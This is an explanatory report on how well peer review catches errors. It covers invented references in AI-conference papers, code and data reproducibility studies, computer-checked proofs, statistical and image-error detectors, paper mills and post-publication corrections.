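References invented by language models are a good test of peer review because anyone can check whether a reference is real without judging the research. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Its report, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 invented references in just over 50 papers, about 1 percent of those scanned. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper. GPTZero profits from concern about the problem, but its staff checked each reference by hand and published the list.

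Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by type. Two-thirds were wholly invented, and 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors with the wrong title. Four had a real web address or identifier that belonged to a different paper, so a reviewer who clicked the link would have found something that looked right. Ansari argues that reviewers missed the references because they looked plausible, but this cannot explain every case. One reference listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe", and another as "Firstname Lastname". Reviewers probably missed those because nobody read the reference list closely.

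The true share of affected papers is probably higher than 1 percent. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found that about one in 20 NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented. Some of the gap may arise because GPTZero listed only references that its staff had confirmed by hand, while *Phantom References* included probable cases. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, with half of those papers at the most recent conference.

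In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report invented references in 50 of the 300 submissions that GPTZero scanned while they were still under review. Three to five reviewers had already assessed each one, and some had average scores of 8 out of 10. The 300 were not necessarily a random sample, so the rate may not hold for all submissions. ICLR later rejected every submission in which its own checks confirmed an invented reference, though authors could appeal.

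Reviewers for the 2026 meeting of ACL, a language-processing conference, caught many non-existent references, and the organizers rejected those submissions. A final check of the accepted papers found over 100 more papers with non-existent references, which ACL then rejected too.

NeurIPS was more lenient. Its board told Fortune that it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag invented references, but that these did not necessarily invalidate a paper (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). An author might have given a language model a partial description of a real source and asked it to format the reference. That is a fair point about any single paper, and it also means that the number of invented references is a poor guide to how many papers contain invented results. Nobody seems to have counted those papers, which would be much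 harder than counting invented references because checking a technical claim often takes an expert. By comparison, one of Russinovich and colleagues' reference scans cost about four cents per paper.

### Better papers and better decisions

Reviewers can miss most of a paper's errors and still improve it. In 1994, Goodman and colleagues compared 111 manuscripts at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* before and after review and editing, and found improvement on 33 of 34 measures of quality, though they could not separate the reviewers' contribution from the editors'. In a study by Kim and colleagues, specialists judged 48 percent of the criticisms from each paper's top-rated human reviewer to be correct, significant and well supported. At that rate, a typical seven-point review would still contain three or four useful corrections.

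*Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?*, a simulation study, found that editors can offset some of the faults of peer review by rejecting weak papers before review and not relying strictly on reviewers' recommendations.

A reviewer also doesn't need to find every error to give the right advice. Untrained reviewers of the second *BMJ* paper found an average of only 2.13 of its nine major errors, yet 76 percent of them recommended rejection. If three such reviewers had judged the paper independently, there would have been a 99 percent chance that at least one recommended rejection. This protection depends on the paper having many flaws that could each justify rejection. If a paper has only one serious error and each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of finding it, three independent reviewers will all miss it about a third of the time.

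## Code, data and long proofs that reviewers do not check

Reviewers can rarely find an error that lies outside the manuscript. Much research now depends on code, and a mistake in the code can produce a table that looks reasonable. Some mathematical proofs are also too long for any referee to check in full.

### What reviewers receive

A reviewer normally gets the manuscript, often with a supplementary file, and sometimes a link to the data and code. Few journals require the reviewer to open the link, let alone run the code. Sometimes the data and code are not yet available during review. The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes several leading economics journals, collects them only after an editor has conditionally accepted a paper, according to Vilhuber, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification*. The reviewers have usually finished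 by then.

Running the code can also take longer than reviewing the whole paper. A graduate student needs 10 to 15 hours to reproduce a single finding, according to BITSS's *Teaching Resources for Computational Reproducibility in Economics*, a course module, while Aczel and colleagues assumed six hours for an entire review. The reviewer may also need a license for commercial software such as Stata or MATLAB, which economists use heavily, or permission to see confidential records. In machine learning, repeating an experiment can mean training a large model again, on hardware the reviewer does not have.

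In a survey that Ware reported in 2008, 63 percent of reviewers thought checking data was desirable in principle, and about half said they would be prepared to do it themselves. It is harder to establish how many actually open the files, but the condition of deposited files suggests that few people try to run them before publication.

### What happens when someone tries

In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2021) downloaded 2,109 packages of data and code from Harvard Dataverse, an online archive. They tried to run the files written in R, a statistical programming language. Each file had up to an hour to run on a fresh system, and 74 percent crashed on the first attempt. Some of the most common faults were trivial, such as a reference to a folder that existed only on the author's computer. After a program fixed the simplest faults,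 56 percent of the files still crashed.

The packages dated from 2010 to 2020, so some of the code probably worked when it was new and broke as other software changed. Trisovic and colleagues did not compare the output with the papers, so the files that ran may still have given different numbers.

In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2022) reran the code in published notebooks and compared the new output with the original. A program can do this because a Jupyter notebook keeps code, explanation and output in one document. They tried 4,169 notebooks that listed the software they needed. The software installed for 2,684 of them, of which 396 ran to the end and 245 gave identical results. A larger version of the study (2023) reran 10,388 notebooks after installing their software, and 879 gave identical results.

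A person can often fix in minutes a fault that stops an automated test, so these rates are close to a worst case. In four other projects, people did the checking:

- Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018) asked the authors of 204 papers in *Science* for their data and code, which the journal required them to share on request.
- Fišar and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility in Management Science*, recruited more than 700 reviewers to check nearly 500 articles from that journal, which introduced a new data and code policy in 2019.
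- Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a random sample of 600 papers from 62 journals, published between 2009 and 2018.
- Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, checked 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code.

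| Study | Tried | How far the checkers got | Results that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trisovic and colleagues | 9,078 R files | 74% crashed, 56% after repairs | Not compared |
| Samuel and Mietchen | 4,169 notebooks | 9.5% ran to the end | 5.9% |
| Stodden and colleagues | 204 papers | Authors supplied material for 44% | About 26% |
| Fišar and colleagues | Articles under the 2019 policy | Some data inaccessible for 29% | 68% fully or largely |
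| Miske and colleagues | 600 papers | 24% had data from the authors; 143 papers tested | 54% of those tested exactly, 74% at least approximately |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 110 articles | All from journals that require sharing | More than 85% of claims |

The 26 percent reproducibility rate for *Science* is an extrapolation, although *A tutorial on computationally reproducible research* and other summaries report it as a count. Stodden and colleagues judged 56 of the 204 papers potentially reproducible, tried to reproduce 22 of those and succeeded with 21.

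Most of the failures in these four projects come from missing material. When reviewers of *Management Science* articles had the data and suitable hardware and software, they fully or largely reproduced more than 95 percent of the articles. Before the 2019 policy, only 12 percent of the journal's articles came with replication material, and reviewers could reproduce just over half of those. The policy therefore mainly changed how many papers anyone could check. In the sample of 600, the team confirmed at least approximate results for 105 papers, or 17.5 percent. Most of the others may be sound, but nobody could test them.

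Authors don't always share their data and code, even when a journal requires it. Brodeur looked up 75 articles that used public data and were published in the *Journal of Development Economics* in 2022, and 47 had no replication package despite the journal's mandatory policy. When Brodeur wrote to the authors, seven supplied one. Some had not known about the policy, and a few believed they had already sent their files to the journal.

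Reproducing a paper's results depends on its code as much as its data. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, from the Center for Open Science, reports that when authors had shared both, the social-science team reproduced 91 percent of papers at least approximately and 77 percent exactly. When analysts had only the data and had to write new code from the paper's description, they matched about 43 percent exactly, according to the accepted manuscript by Miske and colleagues. When they also had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources, they matched 11 percent. A paper's text often leaves out choices that affect the numbers, and reviewers usually read only the text.

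Checkers cause some of these failures themselves. *A tutorial on computationally reproducible research* reports that when 85 teams tried to reproduce the same study, those with the original code exactly matched the published numbers 77 percent of the time, and those without it 48 percent. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against a paper, especially if the checker had to reconstruct the analysis.

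There is less evidence of this kind for AI research. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* describes an audit by Gundersen and Kjensmo of 400 papers from two conferences. They scored each paper's documentation of its methods, data and experiments, but did not run the code. None of the 325 papers to which the test applied qualified as fully reproducible.

### Results that match and are still wrong

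If a researcher means to exclude people under 18 from a study but accidentally excludes everyone under 81, a checker who reruns the code will get the same wrong answer and report a match. The Economic Journal's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that its checks do not screen for coding errors, or for differences between what a paper says its code does and what the code actually does.

Finding such errors requires reading the code. In an earlier version of the Brodeur study, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, the teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the 110 papers, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages. More than 85 percent of the claims were still reproducible. When the teams made reasonable changes to the analysis, such as using different control variables, 72 percent of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and pointed in the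 same direction.

Brodeur and colleagues report that each team worked on its paper on an average of 13 days, though not necessarily all day. About 8 percent of teams needed more than 100 days, usually because they had found a major error and had to discuss it with the authors. No journal could ask an ordinary reviewer to spend that much time. Authors could catch some coding errors by writing automatic tests, but Trisovic and colleagues found no use of R's standard testing libraries in the packages they examined.

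### Fabricated patient data

A checker who has the raw data can also look for fraud. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist who screened clinical trials for *Anaesthesia*, examined all 526 trials that the journal considered between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153, the authors supplied a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. For the other 373, Carlisle had only the summary figures in the manuscript, which is what a reviewer normally sees.

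In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) judged that 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44 percent) contained false data, compared with 6 of the 373 without (2 percent). Carlisle classed 40 trials with spreadsheets and three without as "zombies", meaning that false data made them worthless. Raw data can reveal blocks of rows copied from one part of a spreadsheet to another, even when the averages in the manuscript look normal.

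If false data had been equally common in both groups, Carlisle would have caught only about one case in 27 from the manuscript alone. But false data may have been more common among the 153 trials, because editors had reasons for asking those particular authors for their data. The verdicts also rest on one person's judgment. Even if false data was only a quarter as common in the trials Carlisle judged from the manuscript alone, he would still have missed most of it, despite being far more practiced at finding it than an ordinary reviewer.

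### What a proper check costs

Some journals employ people to run authors' code. The *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* checked 24 empirical papers this way from September 2012 onward, and only four replication packages needed no changes. In 14 of the 24 papers, the results differed from those that the authors' own code produced, according to *Lessons from a Decade of Replications* (2016).

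The AEA runs the largest operation of this kind. Its data editor, the economist Lars Vilhuber, has a lab at Cornell University where undergraduates read the instructions, trace where the data came from, run the programs and compare the output with the paper. More experienced students and then Vilhuber check each report before the authors receive it. Since 2018 the lab has received 2,791 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports, or 1.6 per manuscript, according to the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing*. So far, 201 undergraduates have taken part, each after about 20 hours of training.

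Vilhuber and colleagues do not say how many hours a paper takes, but their staffing figures allow a rough estimate. In a typical week, 15 to 20 students worked up to 10 hours each, and the lab handled 415 manuscripts in a year. Over 50 weeks, that is 7,500 to 10,000 hours, or 18 to 24 hours per manuscript. At the starting wage of $13.45, each manuscript would cost $240 to $325, excluding supervisors. The actual hours could be lower, since not every student works the full 10 hours, or higher, since some work longer in the summer. The estimate is similar to the 18 hours that three reviews of an accepted paper take under Aczel and colleagues' assumptions.

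Other journals report less time. William Jacoby, then editor of the *American Journal of Political Science*, and colleagues wrote in Inside Higher Ed that checking a manuscript's code and data took the journal an average of eight person-hours and added a median of 53 days to publication. Much of that delay came from authors revising their files. By 2019 the checks took about six hours, and only 10 percent of submissions passed without revision, according to Whole Tale's *Political Science*. *Economics of Research Reproducibility* (2022) estimates that the highest level of reproducibility could cost $365 per paper.

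Difficult cases can take far more effort. *Reproducible analytical pipelines for healthcare discrete‑event simulation* describes an attempt to reproduce seven computational physics articles, with up to 40 hours of troubleshooting on each. Every attempt succeeded only in part. Journals set limits on this effort. For example, the Royal Economic Society tells the people who check papers for its *Economic Journal* to give up on a result if they still can't see how to reproduce it after 60 minutes.

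An eight-hour check of each of the 4.7 million articles in the Dimensions database for 2020 would have taken about 38 million hours, or 29 percent of the 131 million hours that Aczel and colleagues estimated for reviewing. Many articles have no code, so the real need would be smaller. Trained students can do much of the work, which makes it easier to expand than expert review, but they have to be paid, and Vilhuber expects the AEA to cut the lab's budget.

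Computer science conferences rely on volunteers instead. In artifact evaluation, organizers invite authors to submit their software after a paper is accepted, and a separate committee, often made up largely of doctoral students, installs it and tries to repeat the main results. Papers that pass get a badge. Participation is usually optional, so authors whose code is poor can stay out. In CODECHECK, a narrower scheme that Daniel Nüst and Stephen Eglen started, a volunteer runs the author's code and publishes a certificate recording what it produced, without judging whether the method makes sense.

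### Proofs too long to referee

A referee can in principle check every step of a mathematical proof, but some proofs are too long to check in practice. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. It had about 250 pages of text and some three gigabytes of code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned it to a panel of 12 referees. After about four years they reported that they were 99 percent certain of the proof but could not certify all the calculations, and had run out of energy. The journal published the paper in 2005.

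Hales had meanwhile started a project to verify the proof with proof assistants, programs that accept a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Someone must first rewrite the argument in a formal language, including all the steps that mathematicians normally leave to the reader. Hales and about 20 collaborators finished in 2014, 11 years after they began. They confirmed the theorem and corrected errors in the original text.

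The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, the structures that mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Referees judged it one article at a time, which made it easy to overlook a gap between articles. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one case depended on a manuscript that its author never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed that gap in 2004 with more than 1,000 pages of new argument.

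Mathematicians have been rewriting the proof in a more orderly form, and readers have found mistakes in the new version too. Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues, in *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, thank 18 people by name for reporting errors. Some of the corrections only fix a wrong reference.

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math published a complete computer-checked proof of the classification. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to write 43.1 million lines in the proof assistant Lean, or nearly 2,900 lines for each page of the original. Most of the errors the work exposed in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and conditions an author forgot to state. Axiom counted 34 departures from the published record as more noteworthy, about one for every 440 pages.

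The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result used to show that nothing is missing from the list of finite simple groups. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that a 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves it by another route. Many specialists had studied the 1986 proof. They were right about the theorem, but neither refereeing nor later use of the result exposed the false assertion for 40 years.

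Lean checks a proof against a formal statement that someone supplies. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, discusses 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. Three papers without Lean code were retracted because of a sign error. Xena regards Lean code as important evidence, but argues that AI-written code needs some tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody has yet run them systematically on OpenAI's papers. A person also has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. For the classification of finite simple groups, that means carefully reading the final statement and the definitions behind it, while Lean checks the millions of other lines.

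## How much error remains in published papers

No one has checked a representative sample of the scientific literature for every kind of error. Researchers have instead searched large numbers of papers for errors that are easy to recognize, such as an arithmetically impossible average or a photograph that appears twice. These searches give no information about other errors; a program that checks arithmetic, for example, cannot detect a biased sample or an experiment that never took place.

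Even for one kind of error, the count depends on the detector. Its precision is the share of flagged errors that are real, and its recall is the share of real errors that it flags:

*real errors = flagged errors × precision / recall*

If a program flags 100 errors with a precision of 80 percent and a recall of 50 percent, 80 of the flags are real errors, and the papers contain about 160 errors in total. The number of flagged errors is a minimum only if the program misses more real errors than it raises false alarms. AI systems also differ in how many errors they catch. In Litvak's test with 100 planted errors, the best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30.

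### Statistics that do not match

Psychology papers usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number related to sample size) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The first two numbers determine the p-value, so a program can recalculate it. One such program, statcheck, extracts these numbers from the text and flags reported p-values that do not match the recalculated ones.

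Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values, on 30,717 articles from eight journals. The program could read results in 16,695 of them. Of these, 49.6 percent had at least one p-value that was inconsistent with the recalculated one, and 12.9 percent had a "gross" inconsistency, meaning that the recalculated p-value fell on the other side of 0.05. Of all the p-values checked, 9.7 percent were inconsistent and 1.4 percent were grossly inconsistent. Neither rate rose over the period.

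Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant (1.56 percent) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97 percent). Authors may check a welcome result less carefully, or round its p-value down on purpose. Journals may also be more likely to publish papers whose errors make a result look significant. A gross inconsistency can still be a harmless typing error. If an author writes a test statistic of 1.203 instead of 12.03, the p-value beside it may be correct.

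Authors reported 76.6 percent of results as significant, and only 74.4 percent were significant after recalculation. Nuijten and colleagues attribute this 2.2-point difference to gross inconsistencies, but the error rates they report explain only about one point. Roughly 3,100 of the 258,105 results lost significance and 500 gained it, a net loss of 2,600. One-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction, may explain some of the rest, because statcheck assumes by default that tests are two-tailed.

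### The dispute over statcheck

Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, objected that statcheck cannot handle corrected p-values. Researchers who run many tests, or whose data violate a test's assumptions, often have to adjust their p-values upward. If they report the adjusted p-value with the original degrees of freedom, as is common, statcheck finds a mismatch. It would also pass a paper that wrongly omitted the correction. In one of Schmidt's own papers, statcheck flagged 18 of the 86 results it could read, of which four were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms.

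The program's developers replied with *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). They found that corrections were more common than they had first estimated but did not cause the high error rates. They estimated statcheck's recall at 85.3 to 100 percent, depending on its settings and their assumptions. Schmidt used their data to calculate a recall of 52 percent.

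Schmidt and statcheck's developers seem to disagree mainly about whether errors in tests that statcheck cannot read count as misses. By Schmidt's count, statcheck correctly flagged 29 of 1,120 tests and missed an estimated 27 errors, but it could not read 435 of the tests. If the overall error rate of 5 percent holds for those 435, they contain about 22 of the missed errors. Among the tests it could read, statcheck would then have caught 29 errors and missed five, a recall of 85.3 percent, which matches the developers' lower figure.

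Statcheck also raised 19 false alarms in this set, so only 60 percent of its flags were correct. A flag is a reason to recheck a result, but weak evidence of a mistake. The estimate that about half of articles contain an inconsistency has better support, because studies that checked articles by hand found similar rates. In one, which Nuijten and colleagues cite, 53 percent of 49 psychology articles had an inconsistency and 14 percent had a gross one.

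A clean statcheck report is not strong evidence either. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested the program on 187 short examples and found that it skipped a result when a semicolon replaced a comma. The program leaves skipped results out of its report, so an author may not notice that it never checked them.

Despite these faults, statcheck may help journals. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared two psychology journals that had adopted statcheck with two similar ones that had not, using more than 7,000 articles. Inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply at the journals that used it. The journals had chosen whether to adopt statcheck, so other changes there could have contributed.

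### Averages that cannot exist

The GRIM test needs even less information than statcheck. Suppose 28 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and a paper reports an average of 5.19. Every answer is a whole number, so the total must be one too. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so the reported average is impossible.

The test works only for groups of fewer than 100 when averages are rounded to two decimal places. In a group of 28, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings after the decimal point can occur, so the test would catch about 72 percent of randomly mistyped averages. In a group of 75, it would catch 25 percent.

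In *The GRIM test*, Brown and Heathers (2016) examined 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals and could test 71 of them. They found at least one impossible number in 36 of those 71, and judged the problems minor in 15 articles, moderate in five and substantial in 16.

Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind the 21 more serious cases, and nine authors supplied data or enough detail to check. All nine articles had reporting errors. In several, the average was right but the authors had misreported the number of participants. In another, a spreadsheet formula had included the average of one group as a data point in the next. Brown and Heathers thought there was a strong case for retracting one of the nine. They also found that they had misread one article, mistaking an average over several questions for an average over one. An average over several questions can take more values,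 so the simple version of the test does not apply.

### Duplicated images

Biologists often present evidence as photographs, such as Western blots, which show proteins as dark bands. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, looked for images that authors had reused to represent different experiments. Bik inspected 20,621 papers by eye, and the team counted a case only if the other two agreed. They found duplications in 782 papers, or 3.8 percent.

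About 29 percent of these papers contained simple duplicates, which can easily result from inserting the wrong file. Another 46 percent contained duplicates that were shifted, rotated or reversed, and 25 percent contained altered images, such as a blot with a copied band. The last two kinds are more likely to be deliberate, though Bik and colleagues could not establish intent. The share of papers with any of these problems ranged from 0.3 percent at the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which inspected images before publication, to 12.4 percent at the *International Journal of Oncology*.

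Bik's search covered only duplicates within a single paper, but software can now compare a paper with millions of others. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025), in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, used such software to check 608 animal studies of treatments for brain injury after a type of bleeding around the brain. They were suspicious because hundreds of compounds seemed to work in animals, although no treatment works well in patients. They found problems in 243 studies (40 percent), nearly all involving images. In 133, an image overlapped with one in a different article. The rate is probably much lower in most fields, because the team investigated this one after becoming suspicious of it.

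The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) used the same software on manuscripts its journals had accepted but not yet published. Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues (2025), in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, report duplications in 3.9 percent of manuscripts and conclude that the problem has not grown since Bik's study. But they divided the 248 affected manuscripts by all 6,416 accepted manuscripts, although they had screened only 2,627. The rate among screened manuscripts was 9.4 percent.

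That does not show that duplication has more than doubled, because the software may find cases that a person would miss. ASM's count also includes some undisclosed reuse of control images, which Bik's team did not count if the images came from the same experiment. Most of the ASM duplications were unintentional. Resolving a problem before publication took staff an average of 1.5 hours, compared with up to 10 hours afterward.

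### Gene names that turn into dates

Microsoft Excel converts some gene names into dates, such as *SEPT2* to 2-Sep and *MARCH1* to 1-Mar, and a researcher scrolling through thousands of rows may not notice. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) reports a search of the Excel files that accompany papers in 18 journals. Of the 3,597 papers with lists of genes, 704 (19.6 percent) had such errors.

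The finding attracted wide attention, but the errors continued. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) found them in 3,436 of 11,117 papers published between 2014 and 2020, or 30.9 percent, with no clear trend. The program used in the study also recognized dates that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers, but these accounted for only about 16 percent of the affected files examined. Most of the increase from 19.6 percent must therefore have another cause, probably the much larger number of journals searched.

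By 2020 the committee that names human genes had begun renaming the most vulnerable ones, changing *MARCH1* to *MARCHF1*, for example. The new names take time to reach published files. *Gene Updater*, which describes a tool for repairing the names, reports date errors in 28 of 81 files from June 2022 that contained gene names.

Prestigious journals did worse on this measure, with errors in 44 percent of the relevant papers in *Nature* and 53 percent in *Cell*. Their papers probably come with more and longer gene lists, so there are more chances for error. A reader can often work out the original name from other columns in the file, but in the 2016 study, 166 of the 987 affected files had no such information. Abeysooriya and colleagues acknowledge the argument that these errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions, but regard them as a sign that spreadsheets also hide more serious mistakes.

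### Mistakes in AI papers

Language models can search for a wider range of errors than these specialized tools. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and *TMLR*, a machine-learning journal. They used one run to look for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicted the text, and another to filter out false alarms. They excluded questions of judgment, such as whether an experiment was well designed.

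The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2 percent of papers. More than half were in mathematics. To measure precision, the researchers examined 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2 percent. To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60 percent of them. Applying both figures to the average gives 4.66 × 0.832/0.60, or about 6.5 real mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough, because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The 60 papers were also atypical, because the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in each.

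The average number of mistakes the checker flagged rose from 3.8 per NeurIPS paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and from 4.1 per ICLR paper in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025. Longer appendices do not fully explain the NeurIPS increase, because it also appeared when the checker read only the first 10 pages. Overloaded reviewers could be missing more mistakes, or authors could be making more of them or fitting more mathematics into the same space. False alarms may also be more common on newer papers, since Bianchi and colleagues give a single precision figure for all years rather than one for each year.

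### Paper mills

Most of the errors above could be honest, but paper mills invent or copy research for profit. Some sell complete manuscripts to existing teams, and others sell individual places on the author list, according to *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills*. *How to fight fake papers* explains that the price depends on the author's position in the list and how often other papers cite the journal. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an account by a journal's editor-in-chief, reports that places cost more once a journal has accepted the paper.

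The same editor reports that paper mills used to employ people with PhDs to write the papers, and now also use AI. *AI-Generated Scientific Papers* describes how some mills take data from a public database, run a standard analysis and have AI write the text around it. A paper made this way may contain no duplicated images or impossible averages, because its data are real and software did the calculations.

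Editors reject most manuscripts from paper mills, according to the *Journal of Global Health's GUidelines for Authors on Requesting and DIsclosing changes*. Others get through because reviewers are not critical enough. Some authors suggest reviewers who are members of the mill with fictitious email addresses.

Honest reviewers also have trouble spotting paper-mill manuscripts, because the evidence often lies in similarities between papers. In 2018 Jana Christopher, of the publisher FEBS Press, reported that Western blots in apparently unrelated manuscripts had identical backgrounds. Someone reviewing only one of those manuscripts could not have seen the pattern. *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* reports that by March 2021, Bik and others had listed more than 1,300 suspected mill papers, and journals had retracted 370 of them.

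Richardson and colleagues estimated in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 that the number of fraudulent papers is growing faster than the number of retractions. If so, journals are retracting a shrinking share of fraudulent papers. Such estimates have to rely on papers already identified as suspicious, so better detection could account for some of the apparent growth.

### How many papers are fabricated

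Estimates of the share of research that is fabricated differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Bik and colleagues cite a review that put serious misconduct at about 1 percent, and an analysis of 18 surveys in which 1.9 percent of researchers admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data. The survey figure cannot be read as a share of papers, because some guilty researchers will have denied misconduct, and those who admitted it may also have written many honest papers.

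*A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* cites an estimate that paper mills produced between 2 and 46 percent of the manuscripts that journals received from 2019 to 2021. This range is too wide to be very useful, and it covers submissions, many of which journals would have rejected.

*AI-Generated Scientific Papers* cites unnamed recent estimates of "hundreds of thousands" of fake publications a year. Dimensions listed 4.7 million articles for 2020, so 200,000 to 900,000 fakes would be about 4 to 19 percent of that total.

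None of these figures comes from examining the raw data behind a random sample of published papers. Carlisle came closer by examining patient-level data from clinical trials, but those trials were submissions to a single journal, not a random sample. The true share across science could be a few percent or several times that.

### Errors that change a conclusion

The searches for particular errors give a better idea of how often mistakes matter. The next table separates papers with any error of a given type from those with a potentially serious one.

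| Type of error | Papers checked | Any error | Potentially serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent p-values (Nuijten and colleagues) | 16,695 | 49.6% | 12.9% (significance changes) |
| Impossible averages (Brown and Heathers) | 71 | 50.7% | 29.6% (moderate or substantial) |
| Duplicated images (Bik and colleagues) | 20,621 | 3.8% | 1.0% (altered images) |
| Gene names (Abeysooriya and colleagues) | 11,117 | 30.9% | Not measured |
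| Mistakes in AI papers (Bianchi and colleagues) | 2,500 | 99.2% | 27% (potentially substantive) |

Even the last column overstates how many papers reach a wrong conclusion. Statcheck cannot distinguish p-values for a paper's main hypothesis from those for minor checks. Bianchi and colleagues counted a mistake as substantive if it could change some of the results, alter their interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. In one paper, the mistake was overstating the size of a dataset a hundredfold. In another, an error in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

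At ASM, most authors with image problems could explain them or supply the correct image. The journals withdrew acceptance of only six of the 2,627 manuscripts they screened (0.23 percent), because the authors could neither explain the problems satisfactorily nor produce the original data. Some of the results in those six may still have been right, and the screening would not have caught a false result with a genuine image.

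Software can find many of these errors cheaply, and Bianchi and colleagues' checker cost less than 50 cents per paper. Judging whether an error matters is harder to automate. Of the 263 mistakes the researchers confirmed, they classified 86 as substantive and the checker classified 76, but only 62 were classified as substantive by both. The researchers also disagreed among themselves about some of the mistakes.

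## Correction after publication: PubPeer, volunteer investigators and retractions

Only the journal can change or withdraw a published paper, so a reader who finds a serious mistake has to persuade an editor to act. The editor can publish a correction (also called an erratum), which repairs part of the paper, or an expression of concern, which warns readers that its results may be unreliable. The most serious step is a retraction, which withdraws the paper, although it usually stays online, labelled as retracted.

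### From a suspicion to a decision

A reader can write to the editor privately or post on PubPeer, a website founded in 2012 where people can comment on published papers, anonymously if they wish. People use it mostly to report faults, although PubPeer describes itself as a journal club. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023), in *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, sorted 17,244 papers by the kind of comments they received. The comments alleged manipulated images or data in 64 percent of the papers and praised fewer than 1 percent.

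Reporting problems publicly seems to lead to more corrections and retractions than reporting them privately. Brookes (2014), in *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature*, found that journals were about seven times as likely to correct or retract a paper if its problems had been discussed online as they were if the problems had been reported only in private. The two groups of papers came from similar numbers of laboratories, but the finding is still a correlation. Press coverage can prompt an even faster response. On July 23, 2026, *Science* published an investigation into the death of a six-year-old girl a week after she received an experimental gene therapy. By August 3, *Nature* had attached an editor's note to the laboratory's paper on the therapy, according to Retraction Watch (2026), a news site that tracks retractions.

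The editor usually asks the authors for an explanation and the original data. According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, journals of the American Society for Microbiology let authors who could supply these replace a duplicated image or explain the reuse in the caption. Some editors do nothing beyond asking. In Bik's (2026) notes from a research-integrity conference in May 2026, a speaker complained that editors had replied "The authors confirmed there is no overlap" and taken no action.

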